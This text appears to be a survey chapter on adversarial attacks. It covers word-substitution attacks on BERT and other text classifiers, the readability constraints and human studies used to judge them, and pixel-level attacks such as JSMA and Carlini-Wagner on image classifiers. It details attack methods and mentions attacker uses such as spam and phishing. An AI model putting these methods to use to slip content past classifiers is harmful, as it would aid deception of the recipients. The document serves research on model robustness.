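TextFooler's error analysis shows that counter-fitted embeddings can still produce bad replacements. These embeddings give each word one position, however many senses it has. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" only in the sense of giving evidence. It also replaced "biking" with "motorcycle" because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

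Other replacements are acceptable for one task but not for another. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a film review is favourable. But some classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, not that a girl is. Here the replacement changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer is right to do so.

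### WordNet and sememes

Ren and colleagues took most of their candidates from WordNet. This avoids antonyms and loosely related words, but leaves many words with few or no candidates. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that "pie", for example, has no synonyms in WordNet.

Zang and colleagues build longer lists from HowNet, which describes each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using a set of about 2,000 units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and any sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as any sense of the second. The attack replaces only words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. It looks up the base form of a word and then restores the ending, so that a plural noun stays plural.

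The three sources gave different replacements for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". WordNet gave none. Counter-fitted embeddings with a language-model filter gave "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". "Shoemaker" probably appears because "cobbler" can mean a fruit dessert or someone who mends shoes. Sememes gave 63 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "chocolate" and "break".

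In practice, words with the same sememes can differ in meaning because the descriptions are too coarse. Ham and popcorn are both foods, for example, but neither is a pie. Swapping one food for another doesn't affect whether a film review is favourable, but it changes what the sentence describes. Zang and colleagues still consider many of the sememe candidates appropriate, arguing that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning.

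The table below shows how the source of the candidates affected attacks on BERT. All the attacks used the greedy search of Ren and colleagues. The short reviews average 17 words, and for the sentence pairs, BERT has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Source of candidates | Average per word, short reviews | Success, short reviews | Success, IMDB | Success, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
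| Embeddings and language model | 3.27 | 56.2% | 62.5% | 42.4% |
| WordNet | 3.08 | 64.6% | 73.0% | 52.7% |
| Sememes | 10.97 | 74.8% | 80.5% | 66.3% |

Sememes gave over three times as many candidates as WordNet or embeddings and had the highest success rate on all three datasets. Yoo and colleagues' results in the previous section show the same advantage for HowNet over WordNet. The number of candidates doesn't fully explain the success rates, because WordNet gave slightly fewer than embeddings for the short reviews and still did better. The settings from Alzantot and colleagues also limit the embedding list to four words.

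Zang and colleagues also tested two other searches, but their paper gives the same six success rates for two different combinations of list and search. At least one of those rows is probably a mistake, so the table uses the results from the greedy search.

Loosening the limits on the embedding list lets in more replacement words. With a genetic search, this raised the success rate on short reviews from 66.2% to 83.5%, but lowered the share of altered reviews that human raters still labeled correctly from 74.5% to 56.5%.

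### Predictions from masked language models

WordNet and embeddings give a word the same initial candidates wherever it appears, and any check that they fit the sentence comes afterwards. A masked language model such as BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so its most likely predictions for a position can serve as candidates that already take the context into account.

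*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the original BERT to attack classifiers, including versions of BERT fine-tuned for a particular task. It leaves the word to be replaced visible, which makes BERT's predictions more likely to resemble that word. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, because nothing else in the sentence indicates which animal is meant. Because no words are hidden, BERT also needs to process the text only once to produce the $K$ most likely predictions for every position.

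BERT splits rare words into pieces. If a word has $t$ pieces with $K$ candidates each, there are $K^t$ combinations, so three pieces with ten candidates each would give 1,000. The attack joins the pieces back into words, uses BERT to score how plausible each combination is, and keeps the best $K$. When Li and colleagues left words with several pieces unchanged, BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews after the attack was 7.1%, compared with 5.1% when the attack could replace them.

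Antonyms are again a problem, since "good" and "bad" are both likely after "the film was". The attack uses a synonym dictionary to remove them, but only for sentiment classifiers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words. In their examples, "some rooms have balconies" becomes "many rooms have balconies", and "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it".

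BERT-ATTACK lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. TextFooler checks sentence similarity before accepting a replacement, while BERT-ATTACK has no such check during its search. When Jin and colleagues removed the check from TextFooler, accuracy fell to 11.2% with 4.0% of the words changed, so BERT-ATTACK's better result on these reviews may be due more to the missing check than to better candidates from its masked language model. BERT-ATTACK still needed fewer queries, averaging 454 compared with 884 for TextFooler without the check.

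*Fraud's Bargain Attack*, by Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), combines masked predictions with embedding neighbours. Unlike BERT-ATTACK, it hides the original word. It then draws a replacement $o$ at random, with probability

$$p(o) = a_1\, p_{\text{model}}(o) + a_2\, p_{\text{top}}(o) + a_3\, p_{\text{near}}(o)$$

Here $p_{\text{model}}$ is the masked model's probability for the word. Of the other two terms, one gives equal probability to each of the model's $k$ most likely words, and the other does the same for the original word's $k$ nearest neighbours. The weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ sum to one.

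Suppose the attack hides "dull" in a film review, and the model gives "great" a probability of 0.30 and "boring" 0.08. Let $k$ be 10 and the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Both words are among the model's top ten, but only "boring" is a neighbour of "dull". The combined probability is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.090 for "great" and 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.096 for "boring". Mixing in the neighbours removes the large advantage of "great", but the attack is still almost as likely to choose "great" as "boring". The neighbours may also include antonyms, because they come from BERT's own embeddings without counter-fitting.

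The attack can also insert and remove words. To insert a word, it places a gap before the chosen word and draws candidates from the masked model's predictions for that gap. It omits the neighbour term because there is no original word to match. Samanta and Mehta's attack had already combined substitution, insertion and removal in 2017, although Ni and colleagues write that no earlier work had done so.

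An attacker can also ask a large language model for replacements. The prompt can include the whole sentence and specify the intended sense, so the model could offer "cheesecake" for "pie" but not "shoemaker". However, the list depends on the prompt's wording, and the same prompt may produce different words when run again. Unless the attacker saves the lists, nobody else can search the same set of altered texts.

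## Rules that keep altered text readable, and how well they work

Even a carefully built candidate set contains words that would spoil a sentence, so most attacks also apply readability constraints, which are rules meant to keep the altered text grammatical and close in meaning to the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* uses Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show how changes can go wrong. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning but not the grammar, while changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but leaves the meaning clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" preserves both, but a reader may suspect tampering.

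A search may try thousands of altered texts, too many for a person to check, so attacks rely on rules that a program can apply.

### What each rule checks

A part-of-speech rule rejects any replacement that is not the same part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) as the original word. This protects the grammar but not the meaning. TextFooler has such a rule, yet it changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each of the three replacements is the same part of speech as the word it replaced.

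A word-similarity rule sets a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Some attacks set a maximum distance instead. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them, the two rules are equivalent, because

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

A minimum similarity of 0.75 is the same as a maximum distance of about 0.71. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the limit as 0.75 for Alzantot and colleagues' attack and 0.5 for TextFooler, although TextFooler's own paper gives 0.7.

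In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested this rule on words that TextFooler had replaced in news items. For each word, they collected the WordNet synonyms that matched its sense in the sentence, then measured how well similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings separated these synonyms from other kinds of words. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

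| Words to separate from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The rule excludes antonyms well, which is the purpose of counter-fitting, but it often admits synonyms of the wrong sense because each word has only one embedding for all its senses. The score below 0.5 means that other forms of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours these forms, which keep the meaning but usually break the grammar.

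A language-model rule keeps words that are likely in their context, but few of these are synonyms. When Chiang and Lee hid each word and took BERT's 30 most likely predictions, these contained an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense. Leaving the word visible raised the average to 0.14, and the 30 nearest counter-fitted embeddings contained 0.22. WordNet records no relation between most of the other candidates and the original word. Some may still be usable, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate them.

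Some attacks also run a grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which has thousands of hand-written rules. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an ungrammatical form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

The attack budget also keeps most of the text intact, but one word can be enough to reverse the meaning.

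### Why sentence similarity misses "a real whiner"

A sentence-similarity rule compares a single embedding of the original text with one of the altered text. Samanta and Mehta took their high spaCy similarity scores as evidence that the altered texts kept their meaning; the average without genre keywords, for example, was 0.9732. They reported no human ratings, even though "a real winner" had become "a real whiner" in one text.

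By default, spaCy averages the embeddings of all the words in each text and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages. The review with the "winner" has 63 words. Suppose they are all different, every embedding has length one, and any two different words have a similarity of 0.2. If an attack replaces $k$ of the words with unrelated ones, the similarity between the two texts is

$$\frac{(63-k) + 0.2\left[63^2 - (63-k)\right]}{63 + 0.2\left[63^2 - 63\right]} = 1 - \frac{0.8\,k}{844.2}$$

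Replacing one word gives a score of 0.999, and replacing all 63 still gives 0.94. A score of 0.9732 would correspond to replacing about 28 words with unrelated ones. Real embeddings are less regular, but averaging them also dilutes the effect of any single word.

"Whiner" would also pass most of the other rules, because it is a noun, the sentence is still grammatical, and only one word has changed. A word-similarity rule would probably have rejected it, but Samanta and Mehta didn't use one. They also replaced "comedy" with "funny", which puts an adjective where a noun should be. Their part-of-speech rule covered only genre keywords, so if "funny" came from the list of synonyms, no rule applied to it.

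Later attacks mostly use sentence encoders, models trained to produce an embedding for a whole sentence. Chiang and Lee found that these have a similar weakness. With TextFooler's usual encoder, replacing up to ten words with random common words kept the average similarity to the original at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the encoders directly by searching for antonyms that change the embedding as little as possible.

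In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found a further problem in the version of TextFooler they tested, which compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original. Each comparison must give a similarity of at least 0.878, which corresponds to an angle of at most 28.6 degrees between the embeddings. Two changes in the same direction could therefore turn the embedding by 57.2 degrees, lowering its similarity to the original to 0.54.

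When Hauser and colleagues corrected the sentence-similarity rule to compare every altered version with the original text, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Without any such rule, the rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so the uncorrected rule had hardly restricted the attack.

### What readers think of the altered texts

Jin et al. and Alzantot et al. both reported that human raters still classified the altered texts correctly. But such checks often had few participants. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists two for TextFooler, three for BERT-ATTACK, six for PWWS and 20 for Alzantot et al.'s attack.

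The wording of the question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* points out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Its raters instead scored whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They rated 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten ratings per example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

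LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of those from the other attack. Raters shown a mix of real and altered film reviews judged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which also used automatic measures and human ratings, found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

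Raters may overlook a few changed words in a long text, so Hauser and colleagues asked about individual replacements. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 word pairs without context and another 100 in an 11-word extract. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 whether they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". One of the attacks, BAE, takes its candidate replacements from BERT's 50 most likely predictions.

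| Attack | Success, news items | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 79.4% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks, at 0.936, but the lowest ratings. PWWS's ratings fell the most when raters saw the context, probably because many WordNet synonyms belong to another sense of the word.

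From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes has a 5.8% chance, and a text with four has a 0.3% chance. Averaging over the actual number of changes in each text gives a chance of about 4%.

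The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is generous, because readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But good replacements may cluster in texts that are easy to alter. If every text had the same number of changes, and 24% of texts had only acceptable changes while the rest had only unacceptable ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid. The ratings of single replacements are therefore stronger evidence than the estimate for whole texts.

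Chiang and Lee checked PWWS without human raters. They found 26,600 replacements in 4,140 altered news items, of which 20.2% were synonyms of the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms of another sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" has the right sense but "urge" doesn't. A program guessed the sense of each original word, so some of the 75.4% may be good synonyms that it misclassified. Chiang and Lee suggest that attacks should take word senses into account, which Karlberger and colleagues had already tried in their spam experiment, with mixed results.

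In the largest of these human studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people judge a total of over 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, covering nine attacks and three datasets. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Separately, they compared altered reviews with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4. The table shows six of the nine attacks.

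| Text | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Alzantot and colleagues, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Zang and colleagues (sememes) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Across all nine attacks, participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

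Readers were less likely to suspect alterations in BAE's texts than in TextFooler's, but they labelled BAE's texts correctly only slightly more often than chance, as expected from an attack that selects words for fluency. TextFooler mostly preserved the label. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses both word similarity and a language model, and its texts drew the least suspicion and best preserved the meaning. The combination of rules may not be the only reason, because the attack also limited changes to 20% of the words.

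The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the right label, but more changes made a text more suspicious and less clear. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear and 25.5% of those they found very clear.

The findings on grammar are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors don't make a text more suspicious, and that people report fewer errors when more words have changed, although LanguageTool finds more. However, participants were answering the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant no errors. The researchers may have counted "yes" as a report of errors, which would explain both results. If "yes" is instead counted as "no errors", participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. In a separate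 question, which this problem doesn't affect, participants compared the original and altered versions and said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors.

### Can people do better?

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowdworkers attacked a classifier by replacing words in film reviews. They saw the classifier's response after each attempt. In a practice round without readability rules, they succeeded on 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 49% of 170 reviews.

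Other raters then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human alterations kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% for BAE. Combined with the success rates, these shares imply that people produced a misclassified review with its sentiment intact in about 28% of cases, and TextFooler in about 92%. Raters found human and automated texts about equally natural in most comparisons. The crowdworkers were more efficient, needing an average of 10.9 queries, while some automated attacks need thousands.

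People also choose more common words than TextFooler does. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, compared the replacements in reviews that had kept their sentiment. The crowdworkers' replacements typically appeared about half as often in the classifier's training data as the original words, while TextFooler's appeared about one-twelfth as often. None of the rules above directly limits how rare a replacement may be. Rare words can look odd to a reader, as when TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". They may also help the attack, because the classifier has seen few examples of them.

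### How far success falls under stricter rules

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* had people rate word pairs and altered texts at different levels of similarity. On average, they agreed that the meaning was preserved when word similarity was at least 0.9 and sentence similarity at least 0.98. The 0.98 threshold isn't comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because it comes from a different encoder. The paper then ran TextFooler against BERT with these thresholds and a LanguageTool grammar check.

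| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating (1–5), original rules | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating (1–5), stricter rules | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success, original rules | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success, stricter rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success, stricter rules without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Success, stricter rules without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

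The word-similarity rule accounts for most of the fall in attack success. Without it, the attack on IMDB reviews succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though sentence similarity still had to reach 0.98. Removing the rule had a smaller effect on short reviews, where each word has more influence on the sentence embedding. Removing the grammar checker raised success by at most about one percentage point on these datasets.

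A more thorough search recovered little of the lost success rate. On the short reviews, the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded 12.0% of the time under the stricter rules, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it used about 4,430 queries per text instead of 27. The stricter rules also made altered texts harder to detect. Readers correctly told them from real ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

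The stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors according to LanguageTool, but the attack also used LanguageTool to filter its replacements. Chiang and Lee found that these replacements were often ungrammatical verb forms that LanguageTool misses. Some of the attack's successes are still convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label from negative to positive.

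Hauser and colleagues also raised TextFooler's thresholds, using its usual encoder and comparing each altered text with the original. With thresholds of 0.8 for word similarity and 0.90 for sentence similarity, the attack succeeded on 7.5% of news items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. They warn that thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude replacements that raters accepted at lower scores. Strict rules therefore lower the success rate partly by rejecting good alterations.

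### What the attacker needs the text to do

An attacker may not need text that looks unaltered. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of someone distributing illegal PDF files. The people who download them know the text has changed, but don't mind as long as they can understand it. This attack should therefore be judged by ratings of meaning rather than suspicion. Someone submitting a plagiarised essay also needs correct grammar.

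Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that phishing emails and fake news have to convey the intended message and also appear to come from a person, so suspicion rates matter. But the study's participants knew that some texts were altered and had to look for signs of it, and people reading their email may notice less. Even so, about 40% of the altered texts in the study raised no suspicion. An attacker who sends many messages doesn't need every one to be convincing, and can also read the altered texts first and send only the best.

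A researcher testing a classifier can sometimes accept visible errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, allows them only if the purpose is to make the classifier more robust. The correct label must stay the same. The relevant measurement is how often people give the original label to the altered text, compared with the unaltered text. If the claim is that a classifier fails to recognise synonyms, the ratings of individual replacements also matter.

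TextFooler's results depend heavily on which of these standards is used. Its altered IMDB reviews kept their sentiment 93% of the time, while Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserved meaning at every replacement. The studies used different texts and classifiers, but the standards also differ, since a long review can contain several badly chosen words and still be clearly favourable.

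A spammer needs recipients to understand the offer, so keeping the label isn't enough. An advertisement for "weight passing results" is still recognisably spam, but it may not sell anything. The human studies above used reviews and news items, so they didn't test whether recipients understand altered offers.

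## Choosing pixels from the classifier's gradients

When an attack may change only a few pixels of an image, the hard part is choosing which ones. An attacker with white-box access can choose them by using the classifier's gradients as sensitivity scores. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), a year before they used gradients to attack film reviews. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), is targeted. Given a handwritten 0 and the target label "7", for example, it brightens pixels until the classifier outputs "7".

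### The steps of the attack

Let $x_i$ be the intensity of pixel $i$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $Z_j(x)$ be the classifier's logit for label $j$. The attack first computes the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. The resulting matrix is the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. With 784 pixels and 10 labels, it has 7,840 entries. Samanta and Mehta ranked words using gradients of the training cost, which is a single number. The forward derivative keeps the labels separate, so it shows how brightening a pixel affects the logit for "7" and for every other label.

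To show why these derivatives are useful, the researchers trained a tiny network with two inputs to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increased the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is very large around that range and small wherever either input is near 0, so it shows where a small change will have a large effect.

Next, the attack combines each pixel's derivatives into one score for the target label $t$. Let

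$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

so that $\alpha_i$ is the effect on the target label and $\beta_i$ is the total effect on all the others. The score is

$$S_i = \max(\alpha_i, 0) \times \max(-\beta_i, 0)$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target class's logit or raise the sum of the other classes' logits. The scores for all the pixels form the saliency map.

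The attack then sets the highest-scoring pixels to 1, their maximum, and removes them from the list of pixels it can change. If the classifier doesn't yet output the target label, the attack recomputes the derivatives on the altered image and repeats. It stops when it succeeds, when it reaches its budget (a cap on the percentage of pixels changed), or when no pixels are left to change. The search is greedy because the attack never restores a pixel it has changed. A second version darkens pixels instead, with the signs in the two conditions reversed.

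### Why it changes pixels in pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions. Their attack therefore adds up the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair, as in this example:

| | Effect on target, $\alpha$ | Effect on other labels, $\beta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| Pixel B | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.20 |

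Pixel B has the larger effect on the target but scores zero because it also slightly raises the other labels. Pixel A lowers them by more than B raises them, so the pair scores higher than A alone. Two pixels can even score above zero together when neither does alone. In the paper's example, one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other labels, and the second has −0.5 and −6. Each scores zero, but together they have 4.5 and −5.9 and score 26.55.

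The drawback is the number of pairs. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs (784 × 783 / 2), and the attack has to score them again after every change. Groups of three would raise the count to 80 million. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 intensities, three for each pixel, and about 11.3 billion pairs.

The attack needs to score pixels in pairs only because it uses logits. If it used probabilities, which always add up to one, any increase for the target would lower the other labels' total by the same amount. Then $\beta_i = -\alpha_i$, the two conditions would be the same, and a pair's score would be the square of $\alpha_p + \alpha_q$. The best pair would be the two pixels with the largest derivatives, which sorting would find. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits because converting them to probabilities produces extreme derivatives, and they reported better results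 with logits.

Later tests don't clearly support that preference. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran both versions with randomly chosen target labels. The probability version changed fewer pixels than the logit version on handwritten digits (45 against 56 on average) but more on small colour photographs (110 against 58).

### Results on handwritten digits

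Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, and it labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 pairs, or 112 pixels.

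The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32, and each took less than a second. The researchers chose the cap after finding that raising it further made little difference to the success rate. The darkening version succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

Images were much harder to turn into a 1 or a 7 than into a 0, 8 or 9, probably because brightening pixels adds strokes but can't erase any, and a 1 or a 7 has few strokes. The researchers also retrained the network with 18,000 altered images. A fresh attack on the retrained network succeeded about 7% less often and had to change 37.5% more pixels.

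Participants in the human study came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each looked at three images and said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, they recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. When it had changed more, the share named correctly fell to 71%.

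The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack was allowed to change. So even its most heavily altered successes stayed in the range where people could usually read the digit. The paper also concludes that people couldn't perceive the changes, but nobody asked participants whether an image looked altered. Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack changes fewer pixels on the same digits, yet they describe its changes as visually noticeable.

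Brightening pixels by less than the maximum made the digits easier to read. With changes of up to 0.7, participants named the altered digits about as accurately as the originals. But with smaller changes, the attack had to alter more pixels.

### Changing the score

The 97% success rate depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, repeated the attack with the same cap on a slightly more accurate LeNet and reached the target in 87.34% of attempts. On a second, less accurate network, the rate was 96.7%.

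They also identified a weakness in the score, whose sum $\beta_i$ counts every non-target label equally, including those the classifier has already ruled out. Suppose the probability is 0.50 for the current label, 0.49 for the target and almost zero for a third label. Brightening a pixel would lower the current label's logit by 2 and raise the third label's by 3. The sum is +1, so JSMA rejects the pixel, even though brightening it would help the target overtake the current label.

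The weighted version of the attack multiplies each derivative by that label's probability:

$$\beta_i^{W} = \sum_{j \neq t} F_j(x)\, \frac{\partial Z_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F_j(x)$ is the probability of label $j$. In the example, this gives 0.50 × (−2) + 0 × 3 = −1, and the pixel qualifies. A further version, called Taylor JSMA, also multiplies the derivatives by $1 - x_i$, the amount by which the pixel can still be brightened. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so a large derivative there is of little use.

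The table gives the results for test images, with the average number of changes in successful attempts. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | Success, MNIST | Changes, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Changes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

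The averages probably understate the improvement, because the newer versions also succeed on harder images that JSMA leaves out of its average.

JSMA also requires the attacker to choose a target label and whether to brighten or darken pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) removes both requirements. Its non-targeted version lowers the score of the right label and stops as soon as the classifier picks any other label. Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every label and in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. For MNIST, that means about 3 million scores at each step. The attack also records past changes so that it doesn't alternately brighten and darken the same pixel.

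In one set of tests by Wiyatno and Xu, Maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for the original attack. On CIFAR-10 it made an average of 19.1 changes, compared with 15.5 for the original. The original attack's averages include only the easiest of the nine target labels for each image, which an attacker would have to find by trying all nine, while Maximal JSMA needed only one run.

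Combey and colleagues reimplemented both versions and tested them on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs. The non-targeted attack succeeded on 91.35% of the images in an hour. Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% but took about twice as long.

### Starting with every pixel

Carlini and Wagner approached the problem from the opposite direction. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time, while their attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and rules pixels out one at a time:

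1. The attack looks for the smallest overall change to the image that produces the target label. It measures size by adding up the squares of the changes, which gradient methods can handle, unlike a count of changed pixels.
2. For each pixel, it multiplies the change $\delta_i$ by the gradient $g_i$ at the altered image. The product estimates how much that pixel contributes to the misclassification.
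3. It restores the pixel that contributes least and doesn't let it change again.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining pixels until it can no longer reach the target label, and keeps the last version that worked.

Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves much computation. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change and ignoring the gradient leads to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The method is still greedy because it never reconsiders a pixel it has ruled out, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the final set may not be the smallest possible.

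With random target labels and no limit on how many pixels could change, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time, changing an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The better version of JSMA needed 45 and 58. Carlini and Wagner adjusted their comparison for colour images because JSMA counts each of a pixel's three colour values separately.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The images had 299 by 299 pixels, and changing an average of 410 of them (0.46%) was enough to produce a randomly chosen target label. The results table lists JSMA's success rate as 0% because they couldn't run it. Searching the pairs would have required about 69 billion operations per step, and they note that scoring single pixels instead makes the attack far less successful. These points apply to the logit version. With probabilities,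 picking the two largest derivatives gives the same result as searching all the pairs, so the size of the search doesn't explain a score of 0% for that version.

Carlini and Wagner's attack makes fewer changes than JSMA, but they found it 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. Combey and colleagues measured a larger difference on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour and a half to produce nine altered versions of one image, while the weighted and Taylor versions of JSMA took 100 seconds.

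The two methods also perform differently on networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and divides the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards. With a constant of 100, the finished network's logits are so large that its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and their derivatives round to zero. The probability version of JSMA then has no usable gradients for choosing pixels, and in Wiyatno and Xu's tests it succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images.

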